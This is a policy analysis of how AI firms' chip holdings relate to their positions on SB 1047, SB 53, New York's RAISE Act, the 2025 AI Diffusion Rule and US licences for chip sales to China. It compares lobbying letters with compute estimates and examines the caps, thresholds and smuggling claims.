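Elon Musk, by contrast, posted on August 26 that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, citing his more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, pointed out that the bill would probably affect Musk's own company, xAI, which was opening a large cluster in Memphis. A week later Musk announced that the cluster, Colossus, was running with 100,000 H100s and would double in size within months, according to Fortune (2024). At 40% of peak speed, those 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, at a cost of roughly $140 million on the assumptions above. Grok 3, which xAI was about to train there, was therefore likely to be among the first models the bill covered.

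Musk's support for SB 1047 is the only case that seems to fit the claim that firms with large chip holdings back restrictions. xAI had a large new fleet of chips, but it owned far fewer than the companies that opposed the bill. Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, before xAI had a fleet to protect. He may also have wanted to hamper OpenAI, which he had sued twice, but the bill would have bound xAI on the same terms.

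The table lists the firms' positions beside Epoch's estimates of the chips they owned at the end of 2024, in H100-equivalents. The Microsoft and Amazon figures are for mid-2024 and are not directly comparable.

| Firm | Chips owned | Position on SB 1047 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.36 million | Opposed | Own letter |
| Meta | 829,000 | Opposed | Own letter |
| Microsoft | 660,000 (mid-2024) | Opposed | Letter, as reported |
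| Amazon | 290,000 (mid-2024) | Probably opposed | A campaign group's account |
| xAI | 167,000 | For | Musk's personal post |
| OpenAI | almost none | Opposed | Own letter |
| Anthropic | almost none | Leaned for, after amendments | Own letters |

The four largest owners in the table were all on the opposing side. The support came from a much smaller owner and a renter.

Companies' letters also did not reliably reflect their researchers' views. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill, although three of those five companies were lobbying against it. The employees argued that it was reasonable to expect leading companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms and to guard against those harms.

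### Startups, investors and open-source developers

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, circulated a letter against the bill, and more than 130 startup founders signed it. According to The Markup, they feared that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech" and that software developers might go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a reading that Wiener disputed. The fear of jail came from the perjury clause, which punished lying to the state about a model's tests. The August amendments removed that clause.

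Ghaffary (2024) found that Y Combinator, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry. The firm had led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board, so it had an interest in both large and small open-weight developers.

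The developers who owned the least compute criticized the bill more politely. In a joint letter on August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals and applauded its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that releases its models openly, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. They asked for significant changes because, in their view, the developer of an open model cannot promise that nobody will misuse it. Their complaints included the "reasonable assurance" requirement and the Frontier Model Division. Amendments a week later replaced the first and abolished the second, so the letter is stronger evidence of their views on the earlier bill than on the final one.

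### Whether the bill would have entrenched large firms

In April, before most of the amendments, the trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that SB 1047 would freeze competition among models. The simplest form of this argument is inconsistent with the bill's text, under which a startup that spent $20 million on training had no duties as a developer. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also worked hard to stop the bill, which would be surprising if they expected it to protect them from competition.

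Anthropic's position fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than the other firms' positions do. It already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so compliance would have added little to its costs. In its August letter, Anthropic complained that "some companies have still not adopted these policies". Meta and xAI were two of them, and neither published one until 2025. Salop and Scheffman's model describes this situation, in which a rule costs one firm less than its rivals. But Google and OpenAI also had such policies and opposed the bill, while Musk supported it even though xAI had none. The theory, which here has little to do with who owned chips, correctly predicts the positions of Anthropic and Meta but not those of Google, OpenAI and Musk.

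Opponents' better argument was that the bill could limit startups' access to models. Startups often build on models that larger companies release for free, above all Meta's Llama. If Meta stopped releasing its best models for fear of liability, a startup that the bill did not cover would have to pay a closed developer instead. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded to promote open AI, warned that the bill would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". That reliance would have strengthened some large firms at the expense of small ones.

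The strength of the argument depends on how far an open-weight developer was responsible for other people's changes to its model. The August text limited this responsibility by applying the shutdown duty only to models under the developer's control and making a developer liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions, did not pose unreasonable risks. The final clause on fine-tuned copies was also badly drafted. Read literally, it counted them as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, but Consumer Watchdog understood the original developer to be responsible for copies fine-tuned for less, so a court might have had to decide.

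The Assembly committee's June analysis contains the best evidence for the open-weight developers' case, although the committee favoured the bill. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, begins to change a model's behaviour. That is one part in 65 million of the original training data. Yet the bill left the original developer responsible until somebody had fine-tuned the model with almost a third as much computation as the 10^26 threshold. The committee admitted that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety over so wide a range. The same standard of care would have been much harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers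 can watch for misuse and withdraw access, while one that has published the weights can do neither.

Anthropic answered this in July by arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product, but a developer can train a model to refuse and should therefore investigate catastrophic uses before release. The argument is persuasive for closed models. For open models, it depends on the training holding up against someone trying to undo it, which could be cheap to do, judging by the committee's figures.

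Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill became law, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models even though the bill did not become law. Liability in California might have added to that lead, but it was not necessary for it.

The other serious worry was that the thresholds would fall. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Mozilla and its co-signatories expected startups and universities to pass even the existing threshold before long. The $100 million test largely met this concern, because the agency could not change it and it rose with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a researcher might well use 10^26 operations, but would still have no duties under SB 1047 if they cost $30 million.

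NetChoice (2024), another trade group, objected that the cost couldn't be measured by the "average market price" of cloud computing, because large customers negotiate private discounts and nobody could work out the average. The objection was reasonable, but the price schedule that lawmakers had just deleted, partly at the request of large companies, would have made that average much easier to find.

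The cost test also did not protect a startup that had raised enough money to challenge the leaders. Such a firm might spend $100 million on its first large model, and the fixed costs of compliance would be a greater burden for it than for a rival spending $1 billion. So the bill could have given the largest firms some advantage over their most serious new competitors, even though it did not cover ordinary startups and the largest firms did not want it.

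### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill ignored whether a system handled sensitive data or critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them.

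The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint three weeks earlier, that a compute threshold was both too broad and too narrow. Newsom was less receptive to OpenAI's argument. He rejected the idea that California had no role in national security and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He did not accept the startups' reasoning either, since a law that followed his logic and regulated small but dangerous models would have covered many of the companies that the $100 million test exempted.

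### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. Wiener used their recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the cost test with a revenue test, so the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute. It has no shutdown requirement, places no duties on cluster operators, and creates no new liability for what other people do with a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

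According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed the text further to meet opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust definitions. The higher revenue test helps well-funded startups that SB 1047 would have covered, since a company can spend $100 million on training long before it earns $500 million a year.

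Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", which was harsher criticism of SB 1047 than it had given Newsom in August 2024. SB 53 closely resembles the framework in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, including the 15 days it generally allows for reporting an incident, but it omits liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. So the company endorsed a weaker law than the one it had asked for. Anthropic also had much more compute by then, but the bill had changed so much that the extra compute cannot explain its warmer support.

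According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53 turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law in order to "establish a level playing field". These companies therefore faced few new costs, but OpenAI and Meta still reportedly lobbied against the bill. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal policy, and Meta called it a positive step. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that has counted Google and Amazon among its backers, opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, though its position is weak evidence of either company's views.

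### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Its first version was closer to SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for models above 10^26 operations, forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Like SB 53, it placed no duties on companies that only rented out chips.

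Anthropic took no official position on this version. Its co-founder Jack Clark thought it was too broad and worried that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations would endanger smaller companies. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have had no reason to raise that concern in public.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes replaced the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of the agreed version but said they would still prefer a federal law. Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed and helped fund a campaign against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in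 the State Assembly, who was running for Congress.

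## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier chip controls had mainly targeted China and a limited list of other countries, but this rule covered the whole world. It capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import and let data-centre operators apply for permission to exceed the caps. Companies had until May 15 to comply. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before the deadline.

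The Diffusion Rule was mostly about selling chips, whereas SB 1047 was mostly about training. But the rule also affected some chip rentals and some of the models developers trained, so nearly every kind of AI firm had a stake in it.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three groups.

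The first group was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to anyone outside the group. They also had to promise not to rent an outsider enough computing power to train a closed model using more than 10^26 operations.

The third group consisted of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 19 other places, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide to the rule. The rule left in place an existing near-ban on chip sales to them.

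All other countries were in the middle group, which included Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. A buyer there could import a small quantity of chips each year without a licence. The Bureau would normally grant licences for larger purchases until the country reached its cap, and then refuse them. A government that promised to protect the chips could get the cap doubled. Data-centre operators that met US security standards could apply for "national" or "universal" approval, which exempted them from the country's cap and gave them their own limits.

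### The arithmetic of the caps

The Bureau set the caps in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Using its 8-bit speed gives almost the same TPP, because the chip is about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Dividing each limit in the rule by 15,824 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

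| Limit | TPP | H100s | Government's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's licence-free imports in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 50,000 |
| The same country with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 100,000 |
| One nationally approved operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | – |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 320,000 |

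The White House (2025) published the government's figures in a fact sheet on the same day. They match the rule so closely that officials probably started with round numbers of H100s and converted them into TPP.

The fact sheet describes the smallest limit as applying to an order of chips, but under the rule it applied to everything one buyer imported in a calendar year, from all sellers together. A company could not avoid the limit by splitting a large order into ten small ones, but ten separate companies could import 1,700 chips each. This difference between the fact sheet and the rule later mattered in the argument over smuggling.

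As in the SB 1047 calculation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. The 1,700 chips allowed under the exemption would take nearly five years to do this, far too long for training a leading model. A country's whole allowance of 50,000 chips would take 58 days, which was fast enough, but only if one buyer controlled most of the chips.

The caps would also have allowed fewer chips as the chips improved. Nvidia's newer GB200 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 40,000. Under the cap, a country could have imported fewer than 20,000 of them.

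### Approved operators and closed models

Operators based in the United States or an allied country could apply for universal approval, which let them build data centres almost anywhere without applying again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out three limits. An American operator had to keep at least 50% of its controlled computing power in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and allied countries combined, and it could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

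The security standards included FedRAMP High, the requirements that the US government applies to its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. An operator also had to give the Bureau 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre.

The rule's other new control covered model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. Developers needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, and the Bureau would by default deny applications for most countries. But companies based in the United States or an allied country could store their own weights in any foreign country outside the embargoed group if they followed specified security measures. Customers anywhere could still use the models over the internet.

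Open-weight models were exempt. The Bureau knew of none that had reached 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best open one, since no one would have a reason to steal it. Developers could fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without a licence if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

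The new control therefore did not apply to Meta's Llama models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have had to secure their best models to government standards. With SB 1047, by contrast, open-weight developers had complained that the heavier burden fell on them.

### Who stood to gain

The rule gave the big American cloud companies an advantage. Once a company such as Google or Microsoft had universal approval, it could build data centers in Poland or India without competing for a share of the country's 50,000 chips. A local cloud company without approval would have had to compete for them.

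The percentage limits also favoured the firms with the most chips. The table applies the limits to Epoch AI's estimates of firms' chip holdings at the end of 2024 and to a hypothetical small cloud company, on the assumption that all of a firm's chips were fast enough to count.

| Firm | Chips owned (H100-equivalents) | Most in one middle-group country (7%) | Most in the whole middle group (25%) |
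|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.36 million | 95,000 | 340,000 |
| Meta | 829,000 | 58,000 | 207,000 |
| xAI | 167,000 | 12,000 | 42,000 |
| Invented small cloud | 50,000 | 3,500 | 12,500 |

An operator would have needed about 714,000 chips in total to place 50,000 in one of these countries. Adding chips at home would have allowed it to send more abroad.

National approval reduced this advantage considerably. Its limits were the same for every company regardless of fleet size, and it was open, with some restrictions, to operators from any country outside the embargoed group. By the end of 2025, a nationally approved operator could have had 100,000 chips in one country, slightly more than the 7% limit would have allowed Google, based on its 2024 fleet. The rule did not exclude small operators, though they would have found the audits and paperwork harder to afford.

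Like other export limits, the rule could also have lowered chip prices in the United States. That would have helped every firm buying or renting compute there, including OpenAI and Anthropic, at Nvidia's expense.

If compute-rich firms favor compute restrictions, the hyperscalers should have supported this rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of Oracle, wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that the rule's supporters in government said they were protecting American hyperscalers from global competition. He rejected that protection, replying, "we don't need a ride".

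### The cloud companies

Oracle opposed the rule before it was published. In December 2024, Glueck (2024) attacked a leaked draft in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, calling the country quotas its worst idea. He argued that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Huawei, which could make up for slower chips by supplying more of them. He called the controls on model weights "the most absurd idea of all" because a developer could escape them by publishing the same model.

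Glueck's January post dealt with the operator approvals, the part of the rule that was supposed to help companies like Oracle. The approvals required FedRAMP High, which involved yearly outside audits and special staffing rules, and the thousands of existing commercial data centres abroad had not been built to meet it. Most of their chips ran routine business software. Glueck accepted controls on weapons development and on training the most advanced models, and suggested the government focus on the few sites large enough to train them.

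In February, after the final text came out, Glueck (2025) calculated in *America Last* that an operator using its full 7% in each country would exhaust its 25% allowance after three and a half countries. Oracle counted about 143 countries in the middle group. Glueck also thought it absurd that a company could export more chips to a country by installing more at home for video games, and argued that if a given number of chips in a country was dangerous, it was dangerous whoever owned them. Oracle wanted the government to withdraw the rule and start again with proper consultation.

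Oracle's point about home fleets is a good one. The formula gave owners of large fleets more room to build than owners of small ones, and Oracle's fleet was smaller than those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so Oracle would have had less room than its main competitors. Oracle might also have lost some of its business with ByteDance under a limit on building in the middle group of countries.

Microsoft was less hostile. In January it was "confident" it could "comply fully", according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025), but by late February it wanted substantial changes. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) asked the new administration to drop the caps and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier, but to keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on who could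 use them. It said Microsoft's customers in second-tier countries now doubted they could buy enough computing power in future. The company expected to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland.

Microsoft's position fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than any other hyperscaler's. Microsoft wanted to remove the limits on its own growth and keep the standards that a large company could most easily afford. But the fit is imperfect. Dropping the caps would also have let Microsoft's smaller foreign competitors buy large numbers of chips without any approval. And Oracle, which sold the same kind of service, objected to the standards as well as the caps.

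Google, the largest chip owner, strongly disliked the rule, according to Fortune (2025). In its March submission to the White House, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, Google supported the aim of protecting national security but complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". The claim predicts the opposite, since the rule was supposed to burden everyone else.

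Meta's view of the caps is unclear. Most of its March submission defended open-weight models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, and Meta worried about future export controls on them. Meta had no cloud customers abroad to lose, and the rule did not restrict its models, so it had less reason than Google or Microsoft to oppose the rule.

### Nvidia

Nvidia condemned the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". Finkle, speaking a week before Trump's second term began, also praised the first Trump administration.

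Nvidia had clear commercial reasons to oppose the rule. It stood to lose customers in most of the world, and the operator approvals would have shifted foreign sales towards the hyperscalers and away from the neoclouds Nvidia invests in.

Finkle said in the statement that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. This was the statement's only factual claim that can be checked against the rule, and it was misleading. Some gaming chips are fast enough to fall under the new worldwide licence requirement, but the Bureau also widened an existing exception so that companies could export chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the embargoed group.

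### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic were in similar commercial positions, as they had been during the dispute over SB 1047, but they asked for different things.

OpenAI's head of global affairs signed its submission for the AI plan on March 13 (Lehane, 2025). The submission proposed keeping three groups of countries but changing who belonged in them. Any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a low risk of diverting chips could join the first group. The second would contain only countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China or its partners, though buyers there that met the first group's security requirements might still get advanced chips. OpenAI also asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". The Biden rule set no caps for the first group, so this request mattered mainly for the many countries that OpenAI wanted to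 move up.

OpenAI wanted tougher treatment for Chinese companies. It suggested that data centres in first-group countries should not use Huawei chips, or Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks, and that companies from first-group countries should keep control of these data centres. These measures would have hurt OpenAI's Chinese competitors while leaving OpenAI and its suppliers free to expand abroad. OpenAI's stated reason was that the United States should be "winning diffusion", meaning getting as much of the world as possible to build on American technology before China's became the standard.

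Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated April 29, was one of 67 comments on the official docket (Federal Register, 2025). Anthropic asked the government to lower the 1,700-chip exemption, give the Bureau more money for enforcement, and keep the May deadline even if officials were revising the rule. It also proposed requiring high-risk countries to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It suggested one relaxation, letting countries with strong security move up a tier and buy more chips.

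Its main argument was strategic. It predicted extremely powerful AI by about 2027 and argued that the first country to build such AI would gain a decisive advantage. It also argued that power equipment and chips were too scarce for companies to build enough data centres both at home and abroad, so limits on foreign building would keep construction in America.

This was also an argument for cheaper compute in the United States, and Anthropic nearly said so when it noted that chip supply was holding back American labs. But OpenAI would also have benefited from cheaper compute, and it asked for the caps to be removed. Ownership ties do not explain the difference either, since Google owned a stake in Anthropic but took the opposite position.

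Concern about smuggling is a more convincing explanation for the request to shrink the exemption than a wish to hurt small companies. The White House did expect universities, hospitals and research organisations to make particular use of the exemption, but a buyer with 1,700 H100s was hardly a competitor to Anthropic, which had the use of about 120 times as many at the end of 2024.

The table compares the firms' positions with Epoch's estimates of the chips they owned at the end of 2024. Figures marked with another date are only a rough guide.

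| Firm | Chips owned (H100-equivalents) | Position on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.36 million | Opposed, but shared its security aims |
| Oracle | just over 1 million (end of 2025) | Opposed, asked for withdrawal |
| Meta | 829,000 | Unclear on the caps |
| Microsoft | 660,000 (mid-2024) | Against the caps, for the operator standards |
| OpenAI | almost none | For a looser version without country caps |
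| Anthropic | almost none | For, and wanted it stricter |
| Nvidia | no large fleet known, sells chips | Opposed |

The strongest support came from a company that owned almost no chips. None of the large chip owners whose views are known wanted the rule as it stood. They might have been happy with a rule that capped only their competitors, and Microsoft's proposal is some evidence for that. But a firm that supports restrictions only when it is exempt does not favour restrictions in general, so any claim that large chip owners favour restrictions would need to state that condition.

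The timing of the letters is a reason to read them with some caution. Most went to an administration that disliked Biden's policies, so companies had a strong incentive to sound like allies of the new president. Even Anthropic, which was defending a Biden rule, credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundations for it. Oracle, at least, had published its main objections while Biden was still in office.

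### Would buyers have turned to China?

Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia all warned that the caps would damage American leadership in AI. Oracle and Microsoft also expected customers to turn to Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft compared this to 5G, where it thought China had made a similar advance a decade earlier. If they were right, American companies would have lost sales under the rule, and their customers would still have obtained AI computing.

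Anthropic's comment contains the best evidence on the other side. It compared Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's GB200:

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Power (watts) | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |

A buyer would need 3.2 of the Huawei chips to match one GB200, and they would use twice as much electricity. So Oracle was right that a customer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and a Gulf state with cheap energy might have accepted the higher power bill. Supply was the harder problem. Anthropic cited research suggesting that only about 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects, and that this share had not improved since 2020. With yields that low, and Chinese AI companies short of chips themselves, Huawei could not have supplied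 143 countries in 2025.

The warning is therefore weak in the short term but more plausible in the long term. The caps ran to 2027, and three years of guaranteed foreign demand might have helped Huawei raise money and improve its factories. Neither side estimated how quickly that would happen. Glueck did say the rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80%, but the post did not show how Oracle calculated that figure.

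Anthropic also pointed out that American labs had been increasing their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese labs only threefold. It quoted the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, who had said the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. This is good evidence that the existing controls on China were working, but it has little bearing on whether Poland needed a cap.

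### Baby bumps and lobsters

A ban on sales to China alone would still let chips through if Chinese companies could buy them through shell companies in countries without controls. Anthropic argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where chips were going, and it gave several examples of smuggling. Smugglers had hidden processors in a prosthetic "baby bump" and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. One operation had sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company. In Singapore, prosecutors were pursuing a $390 million case over servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic said had been meant for DeepSeek.

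Within days, an Nvidia spokesperson responded publicly that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled in baby bumps or with lobsters.

Nvidia's objection to the baby bump example had merit, because the news report that Anthropic cited was about a woman carrying more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are made for ordinary personal computers. The South Korean case is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic valued the 53,000 chips at $12 million, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost around $30,000, so few of them can have been the kind used to train leading AI models.

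The Singapore case is much stronger evidence. At $30,000 a chip, $390 million would buy up to 13,000 H100s, though the cost of the servers' other parts would lower that number. A few poor anecdotes don't show that smuggling is rare, and Epoch AI's later estimate of at least 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests that Anthropic was right about the scale. Nvidia replied with ridicule but gave no competing estimate.

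Smuggling on that scale helps to explain why Anthropic worried about the exemption. A smuggling network with 100 shell companies, each importing 1,700 chips, could have obtained 170,000 in a year without a licence. The Bureau had tried to prevent this by requiring buyers to certify that they were within the limit. Sellers had to ship to them directly instead of through distributors and report any shipment of more than about 200 H100s. But a determined smuggler would lie on the certificate, and the Bureau would have had to detect the lie with enforcement staff that both Anthropic and Microsoft thought needed more resources.

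Oracle answered that smuggled chips were not coming from cloud companies. A hyperscaler owns its chips, knows where they are and earns money from them every hour, so it would notice if thousands went missing. This is a reasonable argument for exempting well-run clouds from a rule against smuggling, but it does not address Chinese customers who rent chips that stay in the data center. Microsoft accepted the part of the rule that covered such customers and wanted to keep the requirement that operators prevent adversaries from using advanced AI services.

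### Withdrawal

When the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI competition on May 8, the administration had already indicated that it would drop the rule. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the complaint that the caps had made foreign customers doubt American suppliers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the rule's end but thought some export limits would still be necessary. The two companies largely agreed, despite their very different holdings.

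The Bureau announced the withdrawal on May 13. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to issue a formal notice of repeal and a replacement later, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An unofficial copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still included instructions for exporters to calculate the TPP of shipments to countries with an allocation.

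The administration then turned to promoting exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days (Federal Register, 2025). The program would support "full-stack" packages, in which American companies sell chips, models and software together to a foreign customer. The department invited proposals between April and June 2026 and intended to decide on each within 60 days of receiving a complete application (Federal Register, 2026). Oracle had asked for much the same approach in December 2024, when Glueck urged the government to "flood the zone" with American technology.

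## Licences for chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

The older controls on chip sales to China stayed in place under the Diffusion Rule and after it ended. Between 2022 and 2026 the US government both tightened and loosened them, reversing its policy more than once. Nvidia argued for selling more chips to China, while Anthropic argued against selling it any powerful ones.

### From the H100 to the H20

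In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China, according to a timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This cut Chinese buyers off from the H100. Nvidia then sold them the H800, which had nearly the same peak speed but slower links to other chips. The government banned the H800 too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed but very fast memory. Fast memory matters more for running a finished model than for training one.

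In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip and for the MI308, a chip from its American competitor AMD. Officials told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*. Anthropic had asked the White House for limits on such chips a month earlier, as had several members of Congress.

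The halt lasted three months before the administration told Nvidia it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences (Newsday, 2026). In the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of its annual report, Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the new licences. The government's 15% share would be about $9 million.

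### The H200

President Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, and in December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, so China could again buy a class of chip that it had lost access to in 2022. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips there.

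The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, officials judged each licence application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. An outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and Nvidia had to certify that American buyers had enough. China could receive no more than half as many chips as US customers bought, and could not use them for military purposes. The rule also covered AMD's MI325X. The government collects its 25% through a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing.

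Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total, according to a Reuters report that Fox Business cited. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, so the full order would have roughly tripled their holdings.

Few of these chips reached China. Washington granted the first licence in February, for small amounts, and later approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was restricting imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology. In August it let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent.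 Each company reportedly had a US licence for up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced on November 17 that the company had since stopped these sales, but she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

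Kress was in charge because Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier, after revelations of an affair with a businesswoman alleged to be spying for Beijing. Huang returned on November 23 after Trump intervened, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). The halt therefore fell within an absence of 11 days, and Huang was defending sales to China again by December 1.

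Another 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong in early November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. They would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia had reported less than $3.3 billion of licensed H200 sales by late October. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, or the reported number may be too high.

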